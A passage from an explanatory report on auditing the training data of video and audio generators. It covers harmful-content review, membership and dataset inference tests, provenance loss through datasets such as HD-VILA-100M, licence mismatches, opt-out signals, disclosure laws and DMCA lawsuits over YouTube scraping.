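Watching violent or abusive footage can cause lasting distress, and sampling that finds more of it exposes reviewers to more of it. In the earlier example, reviewers who watched 3,000 random videos would see about three harmful ones in 505 hours, while those who watched the stratified sample would see 135, or about one every four hours. Auditors can reduce the harm by using short shifts, muting the sound, or showing small greyscale stills first. But muted videos and stills can hide evidence that a reviewer needs, such as a threat in the soundtrack.

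Models can take over some of the viewing. For *MetaHarm* (2025), domain experts, crowdworkers and GPT-4-Turbo labelled 19,422 YouTube videos. For each video, the model used 14 frames, the thumbnail and the accompanying text. Using a model reduces people's exposure to harmful videos but doesn't eliminate it, because they still have to check some of the model's labels to measure its errors.

Possessing child sexual abuse material is a crime in many countries, even for research, so auditors there can't lawfully download suspected examples for colleagues to review. Instead, auditors usually compare file hashes against those of known material and leave confirmation to organizations with legal authority to view it.

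Random sampling would also be a poor way to find it. LAION's 2,236 matches among 5.8 billion links amount to about one in 2.6 million, so reviewers would have to look at nearly 8 million random images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Cleaning a dataset also doesn't change models that have already learned from it. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) notes that developers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on versions of the data from before LAION's cleanup.

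### When the corpus is secret

Most commercial developers don't let outsiders inspect their training data. Sometimes a model reproduces a watermark or a recognizable piece of music, which reveals some of what it was trained on. More often, an auditor has to look for statistical traces of the training data.

A membership inference test is meant to detect whether a model trained on a particular item. Models usually make smaller errors on items they trained on, so an unusually small error is evidence that the item was in the training data. This signal is weak when the dataset is large. Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models*, tried several such tests on four open models. The tests did little better than guessing on three of the models and gave a clear signal only on the fourth, TANGO, which had trained on just 46,000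 clips. Even for TANGO, the best test identified only about 17% of the training clips with false alarms limited to 1%.

Dataset inference combines the weak signals from many items. The auditor takes a collection that might have been in the training data and an equal number of similar recordings that definitely were not. Several membership tests produce a score for each recording, and a statistical test then checks whether the suspected collection scores higher on average. Proboszcz and colleagues measured how many suspected recordings this took:

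| Model | Training data | Recordings needed |
|---|---|---|
| AudioGen | About 4,000 hours | 900 |
| FIGARO | 176,000 music files in the MIDI format | 300 |
| AudioLDM2 | 29,500 hours | 300 |
| TANGO | 46,000 clips | 20 |

A larger sample helps because random differences between recordings average out. AudioGen required 900 recordings, which implies an average difference in scores of only slightly more than a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to detect in one recording. For most of the models, the researchers think few individual artists would have enough recordings but media companies would.

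The size of the training data doesn't fully explain the results. AudioLDM2 had trained on seven times as many hours as AudioGen, but auditing it took a third as many recordings. AudioLDM2 had also trained for four times as many steps, which may have strengthened the signal. It is hard to predict how many recordings an auditor would need for Xiaomi's speech model, which trained on more than 100 million hours. The experiments didn't include video generators.

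Finding suitable comparison recordings may be the hardest part. Suppose a broadcaster tests its old news programmes against new ones released after the model. The model might predict the old programmes better because it had trained on similar material from the same years, and the broadcaster would wrongly conclude that its own recordings were in the training data. A negative result doesn't show that the recordings were left out, because the signal may have been too weak to detect. Many of the tests also need the model's internal errors or probabilities, which commercial services usually don't provide.

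Even a reliable positive result would show only that the model had trained on at least part of a collection, not how much of the corpus was violent or how often women appeared as doctors. Proboszcz and colleagues want developers to set aside some of their data before training and make it available to auditors, who would then have a fair comparison. A developer willing to do that could also let an auditor draw a random sample of the training data itself, and the auditor could use it to answer many more questions.

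## Provenance, consent and disclosure

A clip's provenance is the record of who filmed it and on what terms others may use it. Most of that record disappears before training begins, because each step of the pipeline passes on only what the next one needs. As a result, even an auditor with access to a developer's files may be unable to recover it.

### One clip's route into a model

Suppose a wedding filmmaker in Lagos uploads a video of a street procession to YouTube. Her logo is in the corner, and the description names the family and asks people not to reuse the footage. A compilation channel copies 40 seconds of it into its own video. That copy then ends up in HD-VILA-100M, a dataset of YouTube videos that Microsoft researchers compiled.

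| Step | What the next user receives | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Re-upload | Picture and sound | The filmmaker's name, the description and her request |
| HD-VILA-100M | The compilation's video identifier and the start and end of each clip | The compilation's title and channel name |
| A derived dataset such as Panda-70M | The identifier, new cutting points and a machine-written caption | The family, the place and the occasion, unless the captioner guesses them |
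| A developer's pipeline | Frames and another caption | The logo, if software crops it out, and the identifier, if nobody keeps it |
| The trained model | Adjusted parameters | Any list of what the model learned from |

The identifier is the most useful information that survives, and Reisner used such identifiers to trace 15 million videos for The Atlantic. But here it leads to the compilation channel, so the filmmaker would find nothing if she searched for her own channel. She could use a perceptual hash to match the pictures themselves, but only if the developer let her compare hashes.

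Removing the clip would be harder still. If Microsoft deleted the compilation from HD-VILA-100M, that would not change the copies developers had already downloaded or the five datasets, including Panda-70M, derived wholly or partly from HD-VILA-100M.

Lawyers now trace the same dataset lineage. Creators allege that Snap used both HD-VILA-100M and Panda-70M, according to *Content Creators Claim Snap Wrongfully 'Scrapes' Content From YouTube to Train AI*. Snap released Panda-70M in 2024, and AI Law Wiki's *Ted Entertainment Sues OpenAI Apple Amazon DMCA 2026* (2026) describes a suit alleging that Apple trained a video model on it.

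### Licences that don't match their sources

Whoever derives a dataset chooses its licence, which later users can easily mistake for permission to use the original footage. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), a Data Provenance Initiative study, measured how often the licence and the permission differ. The team examined 3,916 public datasets, including 95 of speech and 104 of video, and traced each one by hand through papers, websites and code repositories to its original sources.

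| Share of tokens (text) or hours (speech and video) | Text | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's licence bars commercial use | 21% | 26% | 33% |
| At least one source bars commercial use | 99.8% | 78% | 99% |
| A source has restrictions that the licence doesn't mention | 79% | 55% | 65% |

YouTube explains much of the gap for video, since it supplied 71% of the video data and 69% of the speech. Its terms forbid outsiders from crawling the site, even for videos whose makers chose a permissive licence, so the 99% includes footage that its makers would gladly share. The figure also doesn't measure illegality, because Longpre and colleagues leave open whether such terms are enforceable.

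YouTube's terms let uploaders keep their rights but give Google a licence to use their videos for purposes connected with YouTube's business, which may include building AI models. Google may therefore have permission to train on a clip that the same terms forbid its competitors to download.

The text column doesn't represent pretraining data well, because the audit covers only post-training datasets for text. Many of those contain answers written by commercial models, and their restrictions often come from a company's ban on using its model to build a competitor. The speech portion covers datasets for speech recognition. The video portion totals 1.13 million hours, about a twelfth of the hours in LAION-BVD alone, so it represents the public research datasets of 2009 to 2024 better than the corpora that companies use now.

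The researchers found no licence or statement of intended use for 36% of the video datasets. AI-generated videos are a newer problem. One dataset released in 2024, VidProM, added nearly 7 million of them, and a useful record of those videos would have to identify the generator and its training data.

The audit also recorded where the organizations that make datasets are headquartered. North American and European organizations account for 60% of the video hours, and African and South American ones for less than 0.2%. On the Gini index, where 0 means every country contributes equally and 1 means a single country contributes everything, video scores 0.74, speech 0.86 and text 0.92. None of the three has improved significantly since 2013. These figures show where the organizations that set the thresholds and write the captioner's instructions are based, but not where the videos were filmed, since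 a Californian university can compile videos filmed in Nigeria.

### How owners say no

The closest study of refusals covers still images. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, searched CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion links to captioned web images, for signs that owners objected to reuse:

- Copyright notices. About 2.6% of the English-captioned images they could download had one, which suggests some 122 million in the whole collection. Most were in the file's hidden metadata, and the notices in captions, in metadata and in the pictures themselves rarely belonged to the same images.
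- Watermarks. Of 955 images that the researchers checked by eye, 106 had one. The most accurate detector they tried caught 59% of these, and about half of its alarms were false.
- Terms of service. The 50 most common web domains supplied about 45% of the English-captioned images. Some 60% of those images came from domains whose terms prohibit scraping.
- Instructions to crawlers. A site can post a file called robots.txt that tells named crawlers to stay away. Where such a file mentioned OpenAI's crawler, it banned that crawler from the entire site for 93% of the images.

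A ban on OpenAI's crawler is easy to bypass by accident, because the program people use to download CommonPool's images doesn't identify itself as that crawler. Many of the sites also ban Common Crawl, which supplied the links even though it obeys such bans. Lee and colleagues suspect that the owners added this ban after Common Crawl had archived their pages. If so, the published list still directs downloaders to sites whose owners have since opted out.

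CommonPool also records the address of each image, but not the address of the page that displayed it. More than a quarter of the images from the top 50 domains are on content delivery networks, whose terms don't show what the page's owner wanted. A YouTube identifier is better because it leads to both the page and the file.

In some respects, people who make videos have fewer ways to refuse the use of their work for training. YouTube creators can't edit the site's robots.txt file, as a photographer could on their own website. Since December 2024 YouTube has offered channel owners a setting that permits outside companies to train on their videos. It is off by default, but it doesn't stop anyone from downloading the videos and doesn't apply to Google's own use. Creators can also put a notice in the description, the credits or the picture, but dataset lists usually omit the description, and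 filters for overlaid text remove many clips with credits.

Wan's software crops watermarks out of video clips and keeps the clips, while Motif's discards clips that have watermarks. Both are quality measures, but cropping also removes the owner's mark from footage that stays in the dataset, while discarding incidentally keeps marked footage out.

The legal force of these signals varies by country. According to Lee and colleagues, robots.txt is enforceable in Germany, with exceptions for scientific research. In the United States, Stein (2025) dismissed claims by the publisher Ziff Davis against OpenAI in *Opinion & Order*. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) quotes the judge's reasoning that robots.txt controls access no more than a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass" controls access to a lawn.

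### Signed content credentials

A signal inside the file could in principle follow a video wherever it goes. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. It works like this:

1. A camera or editing program computes a cryptographic hash of the video.
2. It writes a manifest, a short record that contains the hash and can state who made the video, when, and with what edits. The maker can add that nobody may use it for training.
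3. It signs the manifest with a private key and stores it in the file.
4. Anyone who receives the file can recompute the hash and check the signature. If either fails, something has changed since the signing.

The hash that protects against tampering also makes the credential fragile. YouTube converts every upload into several sizes and formats. The video looks the same, but the old hash no longer matches, and conversion software often drops the manifest. A platform can fix this by checking the original and signing a new manifest for each converted version. But the compilation channel in the earlier example has no reason to do so, and a screen recording starts without a manifest.

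Training pipelines would break the link again, because they cut videos into clips, resize them and store the frames without the rest of the file. A developer who wanted to keep the credential would have to read it on download and copy it into the record for each clip. The standard also allows an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the picture, which software can use to look up a lost manifest in a database. Both survive ordinary compression better than metadata does, though heavy editing can stop them from working.

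A missing credential is weak evidence of anything, since most existing video never had one. A valid one proves who signed the file and that it hasn't changed, but what it shows could still be misleading. If the seller in the herbal powder testimonial described earlier had kept the camera's credentials, their timestamps would have shown that the "before" and "after" shots came from the same afternoon, though a dishonest seller would presumably remove the credentials.

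### What disclosure laws require

Two laws now require developers to disclose information about their training data. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that offer general-purpose models there must publish a summary of the training content. This requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The European Commission's guidelines classify large text-to-video models as general-purpose.

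In the Commission's template, developers list the kinds of data they used and their approximate size, the names of large public datasets, and the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content scraped. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. For privately licensed collections, a developer mostly only has to state that it has them.

A list of domains reveals a lot about a text corpus but could reveal almost nothing about a video corpus. The main entry in LAION-BVD's list would be "youtube.com", which could equally describe a corpus of surgical lectures or one of street fights. A list of channels would be the closest equivalent for video, but the template doesn't require one.

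California's AB 2013 took effect in January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released or substantially changed since 2022. Developers must post a high-level summary that includes:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and roughly how many items they contain
- whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- when the developer collected it
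- whether the developer cleaned or altered it, and why
- whether the developer used synthetic data

The collection dates would help people work out which moderation rules a platform had at the time. But a filmmaker couldn't use either summary to find out whether a company had trained on her video. A developer could also comply with both laws without publishing a filter's threshold, its pass rate for any group or the instructions given to the captioner, although choices about filtering and captioning seem most likely to affect what a model depicts.

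### The lawsuits over YouTube scraping

American courts have begun to deal with how developers get their footage. In 2025, judges in cases against Anthropic and Meta ruled that training on copyrighted books was fair use, but how the companies had obtained the books remained in dispute. Lawsuits over YouTube videos focus on how developers downloaded them. They rely on section 1201(a) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Ted Entertainment's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) accuses Snap of circumventing such measures to scrape millions of videos. Ted Entertainment, which runs the h3h3 Productions channel, has brought similar suits against several other companies.

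The main measure in dispute is YouTube's "rolling cipher". When someone presses play, the site supplies a scrambled code. The video player unscrambles it with a routine that changes often, and YouTube's servers deliver the file properly only if the unscrambled code is correct. A download program has to run or imitate that routine. The creators also object to rotating internet addresses to avoid detection.

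Whether it is illegal to get around these measures depends largely on whether they control access to a video or only copying. Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs, Inc* (2026) explains that the law forbids selling tools that defeat either kind of control, but forbids *using* such tools only against access controls. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta seeks dismissal of Ted Entertainment's DMCA case based on YouTube videos* (2026) reports Meta's argument that YouTube has only copying controls. In *Apple's defense in AI lawsuit*, Chawake (2026) reports a similar argument from Apple, that access to the videos was never restricted. This argument has some force, since anyone can watch most YouTube videos without a password. The creators respond that YouTube gives people access only through its player, so a program that fetches the file directly bypasses an access control.

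Judges have so far let the claims continue:

| Company | Court | Decision in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Udio (music generator) | New York | April: Sony's claim about ripping audio from YouTube may proceed |
| Snap | Central District of California | August: must face the creators' claims |
| ByteDance | Northern District of California | October: must face the creators' claims |
| Apple | Northern District of California | October: must face the creators' claims |
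| Runway | New York | Must face a proposed class action |

Judge Alvin Hellerstein issued the Udio decision (Bloomberg Law, *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid*, 2026), and Judge André Birotte Jr. ruled in Snap's case (MediaPost, *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle*, 2026). Richard Seeborg is the judge in Apple's case (Davis, *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping*). Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found it plausible that the creators suing ByteDance had suffered harm and that the company had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections (Law360, *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*). The New York judge in Runway's case found the allegations sufficient "at this point", in the words of Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*.

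All of these are rulings on motions to dismiss. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. No court has yet found that any of the five companies broke the law. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* notes that several courts have accepted allegations about the rolling cipher but left the final decision on it for later. These rulings also don't settle what each company downloaded, whether one suit can represent every affected creator, or whether training on a lawfully obtained video infringes its copyright.

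Two lawsuits over the scraping of Google's search results show how unsettled the law is. Both involve SerpApi, a scraping company, and a Google system that tries to block automated visitors. In Reddit's suit, a court treated bot detection as an access control even though people can view the results freely, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). In Google's own suit, a judge dismissed the claim but allowed Google to refile it, according to Techdirt's *dmca 1201*.

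The statute allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court counted every download separately, damages for a million videos would total between $200 million and $2.5 billion. A final ruling for the creators could also affect academic and non-profit projects, which use many of the same download tools as companies.

### What developers publish

The lawsuits give companies a reason to say less about their training data. Amazon asked a Seattle court to dismiss a suit over its video generator Nova Reel, arguing that the creators' claims were "entirely speculative" because they did not link the model to particular datasets, according to Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*. If courts accept this argument, a developer that names its datasets will be easier to sue than one that does not, unless the law requires both to disclose them.

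Recent technical reports already tend to be more open about quantities than about origins:

| Model or corpus | What the developer published about amounts | Can an outsider check for a particular video or recording? |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | More than 6 billion clips, cut to about 200 million | No |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | More than 10 million hours, cut to about 800 million clips | No |
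| Wan | Billions of images and videos, with about half removed by basic checks | No |
| Seedance 1.0 | Safety categories, but not how many clips the filters removed | No |
| LAION-BVD | 80 million videos, with each platform's share | Yes, from the published links |
| Stable Audio Open | 486,492 recordings from two websites | Yes, from the published credits |

Wan describes its data filters in more detail than most papers do, but identifies the raw material only as the company's own holdings and publicly accessible data. Readers can learn that the model was trained on little footage of crowded streets, but not which cities the remaining street footage came from. Anyone can look up the sources of LAION-BVD, but the uploaders never agreed to take part.

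A developer worried about privacy or lawsuits could partly disclose its sources by publishing the number of hours from each large channel and letting people submit a video identifier or a hash to check whether that video is in the corpus. The lookup would have helped the Lagos filmmaker if it accepted hashes of the picture, since her own video identifier isn't in the corpus.

### Licensed footage and a model's values

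Stability AI trained its sound generator, Stable Audio Open, entirely on Creative Commons-licensed recordings from Freesound and the Free Music Archive. Anyone can see who made each recording and its licence terms.

The corpus is small, however. Even if every recording lasted ten minutes, far longer than a typical sound effect, the total would be about 81,000 hours, less than a thousandth of what Xiaomi collected for its speech model. The developers warn that the model can't generate realistic vocals and does better with some musical styles and cultures than others. A corpus this size would probably limit a video generator more, because video generators need examples of far more things than sound-effect generators do.

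A licence also isn't quite the same as consent to training. Many contributors chose theirs before AI models could generate sound from a written prompt, and may have imagined a film student using their recording of rain. The documentation covers only the audio, but the model processes prompts with T5, a text encoder that Google trained on web pages without asking the people who wrote them. Zhong and colleagues traced much of the gender skew in video generators to the text encoder, so a fully licensed set of clips could leave a large source of bias in those models untouched.

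A model trained on well-documented data with clear license terms can still be unbalanced. In Wang and colleagues' test of Stable Audio Open, nearly all the recognizable voices were of one gender, though the licensed data may not have caused this.

Asking for permission can bias a training corpus if some groups of uploaders agree more often than others. Suppose professional channels supply 10% of a platform's videos and agree to training for 30% of them, while everyone else agrees for 3%. Professional footage would then make up 53% of the corpus. This would be fairer to the people who made the videos, but the corpus would contain even less of the birthdays and homework that most uploaders film. A developer could reweight the clips or pay for more home video, though either would take extra work.

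Licensed footage can also be manipulative or biased. A company could license 40 testimonials for its herbal powder with all the paperwork in order, and it would have a good reason to offer them cheaply. A stock library that sells mostly staged scenes of male surgeons and female nurses would pass on that pattern even if it had cleared every right.

Provenance helps more once somebody has found a problem. Amazon's reports to NCMEC lacked it. With a record for each clip, a developer could trace a bad clip to its channel, check the channel's other videos and remove them from every derived dataset. The records would also let the developer set a separate sharpness cutoff for each source, or see that one news channel supplied half the footage of protests. The developer would still have to retrain, or try to correct, any model that had already learned from the clips.
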